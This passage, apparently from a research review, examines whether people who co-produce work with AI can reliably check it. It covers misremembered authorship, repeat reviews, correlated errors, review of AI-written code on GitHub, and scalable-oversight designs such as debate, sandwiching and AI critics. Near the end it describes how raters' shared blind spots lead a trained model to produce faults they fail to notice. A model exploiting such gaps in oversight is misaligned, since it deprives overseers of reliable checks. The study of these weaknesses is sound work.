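Evidence from creative work is weaker. Vintar, Brglez and colleagues, in *Who's driving?*, noticed that creative professionals often described handing much of their work to AI and then insisted that they were fully in charge. The researchers asked nine experienced professionals to judge AI's contribution from 120 interviews, after removing the part where interviewees said who was in control. One photographer said they made the creative decisions most of the time, while the judge put AI's share of both ideas and authorship at 90 out of 100. But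 the judges never saw the work, and a photographer can leave nearly all of the editing to software and still make the decisions. The researchers say their results only weakly support the idea that people underestimate AI's part.

People may also underestimate how often they will use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants' stated preferences implied that they would use it on 33% of tasks, but they actually used it on 47%. People who predict their use wrongly might still remember afterwards which tasks they used AI for.

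People adjust the credit they take in at least some cases. In *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of image editing, 14 of 20 participants rated their own contribution lower when the AI suggested the edits than when they started the edits themselves. Four rated it higher. This suggests that people notice at least some of what the AI adds, though it doesn't show that their ratings are accurate.

### Claiming authorship without feeling like the author

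A person can also know that AI wrote something and still put their own name on it. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to produce four postcards from New York and publish them on a website. Participants wrote one themselves, edited one written by GPT-3, chose one of three GPT-3 versions, and accepted one from GPT-3 unchanged. They generally felt that the AI-written postcards belonged to the AI. Yet when they filled in a blank author field, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI for any of those postcards.

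A second study, with 96 people, replaced the blank field with a menu that listed AI among the possible authors, and 74% selected AI. The menu probably explains much of the difference, although everyone in this study also had to use the AI's text unedited. When the same people believed a human ghostwriter had written the text, 82% credited the ghostwriter.

These people had only just produced the postcards, so they probably didn't leave out the credit because they forgot. Some saw AI as a tool that needed no mention, and others worried that readers would think less of them. The survey by Wei and colleagues also found that community norms and the fear of losing credit influenced whether people disclosed AI use, often regardless of how much ownership they felt.

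An independent reviewer who asks a co-producer which parts came from AI could therefore get a wrong answer, because the co-producer may have forgotten or may prefer not to say. A form that lists AI as an option may make people more willing to disclose AI use, but it doesn't help them remember which parts came from AI.

### What misattribution could do to error detection

Poor source memory could weaken a co-producer's check. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a co-producer finds 80% of the errors in passages they believe the model wrote, because they read those sceptically, and 30% of the errors in passages they believe they wrote themselves. With perfect source memory, they would find 80% of the errors in the model's passages, but they would find fewer if they mistook some of those passages for their own.

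Now suppose the reviewer misremembers 40% of the model's passages as their own, and errors are equally common in all the model's passages. They still find 80% of the errors in the 60% of passages they attribute correctly, but only 30% in the rest. Their detection rate for the model's passages is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%. The 20-point loss equals the share of passages misremembered (40%) multiplied by the gap between the two detection rates (50 points).

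With the same gap, Zindulka and colleagues' figures imply that detection would fall less for wording than for ideas. Their participants misattributed 11% to 20% of the sentences written with the chatbot, which would lower detection from 80% to between 75% and 70%. They misattributed 21% to 62% of the ideas that came from it, which would lower detection to between 70% and 49%. The serious error in the tutoring script was in the idea of deleting incomplete records, so people would be more likely to misattribute it than an error in wording.

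Misattribution can also help the reviewer. If the reviewer remembers 20% of their own passages as the model's, they will read those more sceptically, and their detection rate for their own passages will rise from 30% to 40%.

The gap between 80% and 30% is the least certain part of the example, because nobody seems to have measured it in co-produced work. Trouche and colleagues' participants were much more critical of their own arguments when they thought a stranger had written them, which suggests a gap could exist. But automation bias could reverse it. A reviewer who trusts the model more than themselves might find only 30% of the errors in passages they think the model wrote, and 80% in passages they think they wrote. Mistaking some of the model's passages for their own would then increase the number of errors they find.

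Zindulka and colleagues measured attribution but planted no errors, so their study can't show which of these is closer to the truth. A reviewer who checks every passage equally closely has no gap and doesn't need to know who wrote what. The tutoring researcher could have checked which pupils each step of the script removed, and why, without remembering who wrote it.

Source memory could still matter after such a check. The researcher would have good reason, after finding the deletion, to recheck the model's other choices in the same script. But they may not think to recheck choices they wrongly remember as their own, unless they have a saved record of the session.

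## Whether a second look by the same person adds a check

Even if the tutoring researcher has no attachment to the report, remembers exactly which decisions came from the model, and rereads everything as if for the first time, there is reason to expect the rereading to find little. The researcher has spent days correcting this work and has already removed most of the errors they are good at spotting, so the ones left are mostly errors they tend to miss.

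This is the core of a general argument against relying on co-producers as overseers:

1. The errors left in finished work are those its makers did not catch.
2. What a person has missed once, they tend to miss again.
3. So a co-producer's later review finds fewer errors than their general skill suggests.
4. So oversight needs someone else.

The argument is fairly strong through the third step. The conclusion also requires that the other person misses different errors and knows enough about the work to recognize the ones the co-producer missed, and either condition can fail.

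### Which errors are left at the end

Some errors remain in a piece of work because nobody looked for them. If the researcher had accepted the model's results section unread, reading it before sign-off would be a first look, and they might catch errors as well as anyone. The premise that the remaining errors are ones the makers looked at and missed therefore fits people who directed the work or drafted it jointly, since they have been over most of it several times. It fits people who only approved the work much less well, and it doesn't cover errors introduced late, such as a wrong figure that the model adds while polishing the final draft.

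Where the premise holds, leftover errors have already got past somebody, so they tend to be harder to catch than average, and a detection rate measured on them is probably lower than the rate for all errors. For example, Anthropic estimates that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents, but Claude would probably catch a larger share of all the bugs that engineers write. Co-producers would likewise probably find a larger share of freshly planted errors than of their own leftover ones.

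### How much a second look finds

In an invented example, a draft contains 100 errors. Half are easy for the co-producer, who catches each one 90% of the time on any one look. The other half are hard, and the co-producer catches each of those 30% of the time. The first look catches 45 easy errors and 15 hard ones, a detection rate of 60%. That leaves 40 errors, 35 of them hard.

If the co-producer looks again with the same skill and care, they catch 15 of those 40 and leave 25. Their detection rate has dropped from 60% to 37.5%, although they are no more tired, familiar with the text or lenient than before. (Familiarity and leniency, where they occur, would lower it further.)

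Suppose that someone else takes the second look. This person also catches 60% of errors in general, but the errors they find hard are unrelated to the ones the co-producer finds hard, so they catch 60% of the 40 leftover errors and leave 16. The co-producer would still leave about 17 after a third look, so one look by this outsider catches slightly more errors than two further looks by the co-producer.

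| Who takes the second look | Share of the 40 leftover errors caught | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0% | 40 |
| An outsider who lacks context | 25% | 30 |
| The co-producer | 37.5% | 25 |
| An equally skilled outsider who finds the same errors hard | 37.5% | 25 |
| An equally skilled outsider whose difficulties are unrelated | 60% | 16 |
| An equally skilled outsider who finds the opposite errors hard | 82.5% | 7 |

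An outsider who struggles with the same errors as the co-producer does no better, so the benefit of an outsider comes from having different weaknesses. If the result of one look at a particular error doesn't affect the result of the other, the share of errors that survive both looks is a × b plus the covariance of the two miss rates across errors, where a and b are the average miss rates. The covariance is positive when both looks tend to miss the same errors, and negative when each tends to catch what the other misses.

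In the example, both average miss rates are 40%, so a × b is 0.16. Each error's miss rate is 0.3 above or below the average. The covariance is 0.09 if both people find the same errors hard, zero if their difficulties are unrelated, and −0.09 if each finds hard the errors the other finds easy. Adding the covariance to 0.16 gives 0.25, 0.16 and 0.07, which correspond to the 25, 16 and 7 errors in the table.

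A person's overall detection rate doesn't show how much a second look will help. Someone with a 60% rate might always catch the same 60 errors out of 100 and always miss the other 40, in which case looking again would gain them nothing. If every error were equally hard to catch, their second look would catch 60% of the remaining errors, and an equally skilled outsider would do no better. Real people are probably somewhere in between. The earlier experiments suggest that people can catch errors they first missed, since Trouche and colleagues' participants found flaws in arguments that had satisfied them minutes before.

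Nobody seems to have measured how much a co-producer catches on a second look, but Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured this for an AI model in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* They had AI agents review 1,000 past changes to public software projects, each containing a bug that people had confirmed. Human reviewers had caught the bug in half of the changes before the project accepted them, while the bugs in the other half were found only after acceptance.

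One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, listed the bug among its top five findings in 65.6% of the first set and 49.0% of the second. When a second agent running the same model tried to improve the review, the figures rose to 67.1% and 52.0%. The net gain was about 4% of the bugs missed the first time in the first set and 6% in the second, far below the model's rate on a first look. Starting from the existing review may have limited the second agent, but people reviewing work they helped produce don't start afresh either.

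### Different people who make the same mistakes

Engineers who build safety-critical systems have long hoped that people working separately would make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority answer. This is very reliable if the versions fail on different inputs, but much less so if they fail on the same ones.

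*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports the best-known test of that assumption, Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They worked from the same specification and didn't communicate. The experimenters then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

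In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) report that the individual programs were extremely reliable, but that two or more of them failed on the same input substantially more often than expected by chance. Some of the programs contained the same error, according to *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014), a survey of the field. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

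The main result has since held up in a rerun in which AI systems wrote the programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to five AI coding systems, which ran 23 models in total, and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed a screening test. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

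Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were particularly hard or ambiguous. Ron and colleagues trace this explanation to the theorists Eckhardt and Lee, who argued that programmers working from the same document will sometimes misread it in the same way, especially if they have similar training.

Even so, combining programs helped a lot. On average, a single program failed on 387 of the million inputs, while a majority vote of three programs failed on 131. About 68% of possible trios never failed. A second opinion can therefore be well worth having even when its mistakes overlap with the first one's.

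Both experiments studied people and programs making mistakes, whereas a reviewer has to notice someone else's mistakes. The explanation still extends fairly naturally to reviewers, because a reviewer who misreads a specification in the same way as the author will see nothing wrong with the result. The tutoring study's plan had every pupil taking both tests, so a colleague who checked the script against it would expect few missing scores, as the researcher did, and might also accept the deletion.

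Yang and colleagues' results show some overlap between the bugs that human reviewers miss and those that AI reviewers miss. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. All ten models did worse on the bugs that people had missed, by 15 to 23 percentage points. Those bugs seem to have been harder in general, although the researchers collected the two sets in different ways, which could account for part of the gap.

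The overlap did not reduce the total by much. By construction, the human reviewers had caught half of the bugs. The agent, a different kind of reviewer, found most of the rest, which would have raised the total to 82.1%. If it had been equally good at finding both sets of bugs, the total would have been about 86%.

Merging reviews from three different AI models improved bug detection slightly less than merging three separate reviews by one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When an agent merged the GPT-5.6 Sol reviews, detection rose by 2.4 points for bugs that people had caught and 4.6 points for bugs they had missed. With three different models, the gains were 1.2 and 3.8 points. Two people with the same training and documents might similarly be less independent than they look.

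### What an outsider doesn't know

In the invented example, an outsider must catch more than 37.5% of the leftover errors to do better than the co-producer. Because the co-producer catches so few of these errors, an outsider who is a considerably worse reviewer in general can still be the better choice. An outsider who catches half of all errors, and whose weaknesses are unrelated to the co-producer's, would leave 20 errors, compared with the co-producer's 25. One who catches a quarter of the leftover errors would leave 30.

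An outsider who lacks context could easily fall below that line for the errors that matter most. For example, the deletion in the tutoring script looks routine to anyone who doesn't know when the spring test took place.

Yang and colleagues have some evidence on how much context matters, though their outsiders were AI agents. When they moved from public projects to 800 changes from two code collections at one company, the share of bugs the agents found dropped by up to 25.5% across the four models tested. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the company's code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public projects, and finding the rest took knowledge of the wider project or a test run. This difference in visibility explained about a fifth of the drop. The company's collections were also far larger, and the models can't have seen them in training.

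The co-producer could give an outsider the context they need, but the explanation can also pass on a mistake. In one of the public tasks, the code did not match its comment or the description of the change, yet every model endorsed the faulty line. A colleague who hears from the tutoring researcher that the script "just drops incomplete records, to avoid inventing data" might accept the deletion for the same reason the researcher did. It would probably be safer for the researcher to give the colleague facts about the study, such as when each test took place, before defending the method.

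Co-producers don't always have this knowledge to pass on. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,100 blog posts, articles and forum threads about code review, with help from a language model. One common complaint was that AI-written code has no human reasoning behind it, so a reviewer who wants to know why it works as it does has nobody to ask. A co-producer who only approved such code could tell the reviewer little about it.

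### Who reviews AI-assisted code

Software is a good place to see who checks co-produced work, because much of the checking happens in public. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a developer proposes a change as a pull request. Others can comment on it or formally review it before someone with permission merges it into the project's main code.

Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) found in *On Autopilot?* that 79.0% of merged human-and-AI changes had no review or comment from anyone but the submitter, not counting AI bots. The figure was 19.8% for changes that people made without a recorded AI agent. They counted a change as human-and-AI if it was linked to an AI agent and came from an account that didn't look like a bot, so the category includes changes by people who worked closely with the agent and by people who made one request.

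Newcomers' changes received the least scrutiny. Among merged human-and-AI changes, 87% of those from submitters with no earlier code in the project had no outside review or comment, compared with 61% of those from the half of existing contributors with the most code. Gao and colleagues suggest that newcomers may have used AI for easy tasks. They didn't check whether one person was using several accounts, so some apparent newcomers may have been regular contributors.

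*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, about 23% had reviews only from other AI agents, and 16% showed some human involvement. However, in a comparison of AI-written and human-written changes in the same projects, the AI-written changes were slightly more likely to have a review (71% against 65%), and people took part in about 30% of both. The 61% may therefore reflect the sort of project that uses agents heavily more than how developers treat an agent's code.

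Agarwal and colleagues studied who took part in discussions of code changes, using the histories of 2,860 projects up to February 2026. On average, the person who submitted the change was the only human in the discussion for 40.1% of a project's AI-written changes and 21.5% of its human-written ones. This is the closest thing to field evidence on authors reviewing their own code, but it doesn't include how many bugs they found.

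| Study | What it counted | AI-assisted or AI-written | Human-written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | Merged with no outside human review or comment | 79.0% | 19.8% |
| Duma and colleagues, popular projects | No recorded review by a person or an AI | 61.4% | |
| Duma and colleagues, projects with both kinds of change | No recorded review by a person or an AI | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged with no human review | 34.5% | 30.5% |
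| Agarwal and colleagues | Only the submitter took part | 40.1% | 21.5% |

The figures differ so much partly because practice was changing quickly. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged AI-written changes with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the rate for human-written changes. They also cite contrary evidence from Yu and colleagues, who found that individual reviewers approved more of the agents' changes over time and commented on fewer.

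The share of AI-written changes checked by a human other than the author also depends on who counts as the author. If the agent does, the person who submitted the change is a separate reviewer, and the share is 65.5%, compared with 48.0% for human-written changes. If the agent is considered a tool, that person is reviewing their own work, and the share falls to 25.4%.

How far the argument about leftover errors applies depends on what the person did before submitting the change. Someone who steered the agent through ten drafts had already missed most of the remaining errors, while someone who typed one request and then read the code carefully was seeing it for the first time. GitHub's records don't show which case applies, because the conversation with the agent usually happened elsewhere.

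### Unrecorded checks and steering

A change with no recorded review may still have been reviewed carefully. A maintainer can read every line, find nothing wrong and merge it without leaving a comment. The submitter may have tested the code before opening the pull request, or a colleague may have gone through it on a call. Duma and colleagues warn that their results aren't definitive evidence of reduced oversight. They count silent approvals as "no review" only because they can't tell them apart from neglect.

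Some of the unreviewed changes may not have needed much checking. Agarwal and colleagues report that, among projects that merged changes without review, 69% of AI-written changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with only 25% of bug fixes. People seem more likely to have focused their reviews where a mistake would do the most harm than to have stopped paying attention. Skipping review of tests is still risky, since a bad test can hide a bug in the code it covers.

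A recorded comment doesn't prove that anyone checked the code, either. Duma and colleagues sorted people's comments by type and found that 25.9% of those on AI-written changes were "steering", or instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with 1.6% on human-written changes in the same projects. They classed most of the other comments as human review, but that category also included "thanks" and "looks good to me".

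A person who steers an agent by telling it to fix something has often found a fault, but steering also makes the reviewer a co-producer. A colleague who reads the tutoring script and asks the agent to "handle the missing scores another way" has helped to choose the next version. They may be lenient when they review it, and any error they miss will remain in work they helped to produce. A change could get many human comments even though everyone who reviewed it had also helped to shape it.

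### An accountable person or an independent AI

Many reviewers respond to this situation by asking more of the human co-producer. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 AI-written pull requests. Before reviewing one, 41.8% required evidence that a known person would maintain it, and 32.2% looked for an explicit statement of ownership. Larger shares wanted it to pass its tests first (66.5%) and to come with a clear description (56.9%).

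One respondent said, "I am reviewing the submitter's work, not the model's output". A submitter who can explain a change can give an independent reviewer the context they lack, and the reviewer can then look for errors the submitter missed. Taking responsibility may also make the submitter more careful, but it doesn't make them independent of their own earlier decisions. Part of the problem in the tutoring case is that the researcher could explain and defend the deletion very well.

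*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same survey, reports that 29.3% of respondents named unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one. Respondents were also more likely to say they would typically block an AI-written change (43.9%) than a human-written one (19.4%) if part of the change remained uncertain and they had no time to verify it.

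People may not be this strict in practice. The paper also describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers judged revisions to code labeled as either human or AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on whether they accepted a revision, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues for the opposite response, which is to stop requiring people to inspect most code. Agents can produce hundreds of lines that look right but contain subtle errors, and Monperrus thinks people reading on a screen are poorly suited to catching them. Reviewers approve the code because the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort. People also can't review code as fast as agents produce it. Monperrus would have an independent agent review each change and involve people only when the agent is unsure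 or the change is risky enough.

The two sides disagree mainly about routine work, since Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code where a named person must be legally accountable. The field data give him some support on routine work, because a required human approval that nobody puts effort into adds delay and false confidence. But he argues from earlier studies and doesn't compare the two systems on the same code.

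The argument about leftover errors applies to AI reviewers too. Monperrus concedes that a model may miss the kinds of fault that models of the same family tend to write, and suggests using specialised security models and requiring several different agents to agree. He and two other researchers also reran Knight and Leveson's experiment and found that different agents often failed on the same inputs. This result supports using several agents, but not treating them as independent when they agree.

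Calling in a person only when the agent is unsure is also risky. An agent won't flag an error it hasn't detected, so people would see the cases it marked as uncertain but not the ones it got wrong with high confidence. In Yang and colleagues' tests, even the best agent's top five findings left out about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. Yang and colleagues would leave people out only for narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm, and would otherwise give the final decision to an accountable person. The simplified tutoring script could easily be mistaken for one of those narrow changes, since it is short and runs correctly, and nothing in the code shows why the deletion matters.

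## Scalable oversight designs that use human collaborators

The tutoring researcher checked the report by rereading it without help. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to help people with such checks, usually with an AI. In some of their designs the person sees the work only after it is finished, while in others the person helps to make it.

### Judge, questioner, rater and co-author

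| Person's role | Design | What the person does | What they co-produce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge of arguments | Debate | Hears a case for and against an answer, then picks a side | Almost nothing |
| Questioner | Sandwiching | Questions a model that knows more than they do until they trust an answer | The final answer, but rarely anything longer |
| Assisted rater | AI critiques, recursive reward modelling | Rates one model's work with help from an AI | The rating, but not the work |
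| Co-author | AI-assisted safety research | Writes code, runs experiments and draws conclusions with a model | Nearly everything |

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, an AI model gives an answer and then argues both for and against it, and a human judge decides which side is right. Training rewards each side for persuading the judge. In a debate about the tutoring analysis, the side arguing against it could strengthen its case by pointing out that the script had removed 90 tutored pupils and almost nobody else. A judge who wouldn't have thought to count the missing pupils could still see why that matters. The design works only if true arguments tend to persuade people more than false ones.

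Sandwiching, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, is a way of testing oversight methods. Experimenters pick a task on which a model does better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, most simply by questioning it in a chat. The experts mark the results at the end.

An AI critic helps a rater by pointing out possible faults in a model's work. Developers often use people's ratings to train a reward model, a program that predicts which outputs people would rate highly. In recursive reward modelling, people rate a model's work with help from AI assistants trained in the same way. The rater did not help produce the work but does produce the rating with an AI, and so can defer to the assistant just as a co-producer can defer to a model.

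In AI-assisted safety research, people and models together write the tests, run the experiments and interpret the results that others use to judge whether AI systems are safe. Researchers now work this way mostly to get the research done, and nobody designed the arrangement to make oversight easier.

### An early success with questioning a chatbot

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested a simplified form of sandwiching. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that was often wrong. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in specialised subjects. Others came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long. Participants had five minutes for each story question, too little time to read the story.

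| | Exam questions | Story questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the chatbot scored about ten points higher than the chatbot's best score on its own, and much higher than they did alone. They learned to trust it on facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked it about each option separately, resetting the conversation each time, to check whether its answers were consistent. Others asked for background facts before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't bias them.

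Only ten people took part, five on each task. Bowman and colleagues excluded the best performer on each task because the design requires participants who know less than the model. The person they excluded from the exam questions had scored 84% without the chatbot, well above the average for people who used it. The chatbot raised participants' confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%, and they sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible. Bowman and colleagues did not think the method would be good enough to oversee more capable systems.

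The researchers had also made the task easier by revealing the correct answer after each question. In the full version of sandwiching, participants keep working until they are convinced that the model is doing the task well, and experts check whether they were right only after that. The participants' judgment is very close to a co-producer's decision to sign off a report, but the experiment didn't test it because participants could always see how well they were doing.

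### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) suggests a less encouraging explanation for the success on exam questions. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the others. In the paper's reanalysis of the data, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

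By a rough calculation, people who accepted the chatbot's answer whenever they didn't know the answer themselves would score about 76%, close to the 75.4% that participants scored. The calculation assumes that people either know an answer or guess among the four options, so someone who scores 57.2% alone knows about 43% of the answers and guesses a quarter of the others correctly. It also assumes that the chatbot is right on 57.2% of the questions the person doesn't know.

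The same calculation gives 72% for the story questions, clearly below the 76.8% that participants achieved. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on those questions either. Participants could check the chatbot by asking for a quotation and looking it up in the story, which they couldn't do with the exam questions.

Cross-examination may still have helped on the exam questions. People probably asked more about the harder ones, which would make long conversations look less useful than they were. The calculation also probably overestimates the gain from deferring, because a chatbot is likely to do worse than usual on questions that people don't know. Even so, most of the gain could have come from people knowing when to defer. Deferring selectively is a sensible way to use a tool, but it catches no errors in the answers people defer on, and it will add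 very little if models come to know almost everything their overseers know.

### Seeing arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which participants would know very few of the answers. The 192 participants each got four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Their first guesses were right 55% of the time. They then questioned a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, and could change their answers. They knew that the chatbot was usually but not always right. Its answers were right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

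After the conversation, participants were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% if they had always accepted the chatbot's own answer. On the 192 questions the chatbot got wrong, participants chose the right answer 72 times, a detection rate of 38%. On the 576 it got right, the published counts imply that they chose the wrong answer roughly 18% of the time, which is the false alarm rate. When one answer in four is wrong, checking improves on accepting every answer only if the detection rate is more than three times the false alarm rate, and here it was about twice.

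The 38% figure may overstate how well participants did. In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot gave the right answer during the conversation and never contradicted it. In 40, participants got the chatbot to contradict itself or pieced together the right answer from several replies. So they caught only about a fifth of its wrong answers by questioning it.

Half of the participants had also read two AI-written arguments before the conversation, one for each answer, in a procedure that resembles a one-round debate. They were more accurate than the other participants when the chatbot was wrong, and did not seem to do worse when it was right. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no reliable advantage. The benefit on wrong answers, where people most need help, came from an exploratory analysis and needs replication before anyone relies on it.

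Recchia and colleagues cite two studies, by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, in which judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Good models are right much more than half the time, though, so a fairer comparison is with giving people the model's own answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method with human judges had done better than this for a modern leading model.

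### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave participants much more time and let them look things up. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a new estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was again right three quarters of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of questions GPT-4 had suggested they look into.

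The list of suggested questions didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help a non-expert.

After 20 minutes of research, participants tended to be more confident in GPT-4's answers than they had been after reading them, including when the answers were wrong. Confidence in wrong answers rose even among participants who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Over the whole exercise, participants moved less towards GPT-4's wrong answers than its right ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent.

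Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and each one a person verifies may make the whole answer more believable. In their last check, the tutoring researcher confirmed that the numbers in the text matched the script's output, which may have made them more confident in a conclusion that those numbers couldn't support.

The experiment doesn't show that reading GPT-4's answer caused the extra confidence. People who had reached the same wrong answer on their own might also have become surer of it while researching. Ten more participants researched without any AI answer, but that is too few to settle this. They averaged 73%, the same as those who got GPT-4's answer and its list. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two did very badly. Perhaps some people are better at checking an answer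 if they research the question before seeing it.

### Help that works only when the AI is right

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. The researchers looked for complementarity, where people and an AI together do better than either alone, by putting 1,886 questions on science, facts, long texts and possible deception to the model and to more than 420 people. Excluding one set of questions that was very easy for the model, GPT-5-mini got 68.9% right, while a majority vote among the people got 49.9%.

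People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect way of choosing between their answers would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The best rule Xu and colleagues tried, which used each side's confidence, reached 69.3%. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence was unrelated to whether it was right, so calling in a person whenever the AI was unsure would not have helped.

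On the questions where the AI was least confident, some people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. The help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the second gain was not statistically significant.

Those percentages amount to about eight more right answers among the 46 questions the AI got right, and about four more among the 76 it got wrong. The experiment is therefore too small to rule out a real benefit when the AI is wrong. But people tended to settle on the AI's first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. Showing people two options may not protect them much if they assume the first is better.

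Xu and colleagues also had the AI break questions into smaller ones and pass the parts it was unsure about to people. This helped with some reading and fact-finding questions, but not with detecting deception. When a conversation about gardening might have contained suspicious behaviour by an AI, the smaller questions were about gardening, so people were never asked about the behaviour. A co-producer who asks a model to plan how to check their joint work could have the same problem, because the plan may leave out whatever the model had overlooked.

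The participants were members of the public, and experts might have added much more. Even so, they were slightly better than the AI on one of the deception tests. On that test, they noticed attempts to manipulate people, while the AI was better at noticing technical threats.

### Showing raters the evidence without the verdict

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues had more success, partly because some raters saw less of the AI's output. The researchers tested nine kinds of AI help on sentences where the AI rater was unsure, including the 280 on which people had been more accurate than the AI.

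Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help. The best results came from showing only the AI's search results and the passages it had quoted from web pages. Raters with this evidence were right 79.3% of the time when the AI's verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for those without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

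When these assisted raters judged the sentences where the AI's confidence was low, and the AI's verdicts were used for the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% with unassisted raters.

In another condition, modelled on debate, raters saw a full argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. They did about as well as raters with no AI help, whether the AI was right or wrong. Recchia and colleagues did find that arguments for both answers helped when the chatbot was wrong, but everyone in their experiment consulted the chatbot, while Jain and colleagues compared the debate with no AI help. Both results would make sense if seeing both sides reduces the harm from deferring to an AI but adds little to what people can work out alone.

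In a later round, the evidence no longer helped the raters. Practice had raised their unassisted accuracy across all the sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%, and seeing everything, including the AI's confidence, made them less accurate. An experienced researcher checking work in their own field may be more like these practised raters than like beginners.

Critic models haven't clearly solved the problem either. Jain and colleagues cite a study of CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to criticise AI-written code. In that study, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it didn't outperform CriticGPT alone. Xu and colleagues describe the evidence for recursive reward modelling and debate as still limited.

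### What happens when a model learns from the ratings

A mistaken rating can do more damage if developers use it to train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people choose the better of two responses. A reward model learns to give higher scores to the kind of response they choose, and developers train the main model to score well. The main model learns to produce whatever raters reward, including faults they don't notice.

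Random errors do little harm if there are enough ratings. Suppose raters prefer the better of two responses with probability p, and random errors then reverse a fraction s of their choices. The better response will win a fraction p′ of the comparisons, where p′ − ½ = (1 − 2s)(p − ½). If errors reverse a tenth of the choices, the better response's lead shrinks by a fifth, but it stays ahead. The ratings become uninformative only if errors reverse half of the choices.

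Shared blind spots are worse, because collecting more ratings doesn't correct them. Suppose raters comparing two analyses usually prefer the simpler script because they don't notice that it deletes struggling pupils from the data. The worse script then wins most comparisons, so the reward model learns to score it higher, and more ratings only reinforce this. The main model will learn to write more scripts like it. In recursive reward modelling, an assistant trained on these ratings could recommend such scripts to the next set of raters.

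In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) used a choice-blindness test to study how firmly raters hold their preferences. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For four of the pairs, Wu presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen, on the next page, and asked them to explain the choice. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 didn't report any.

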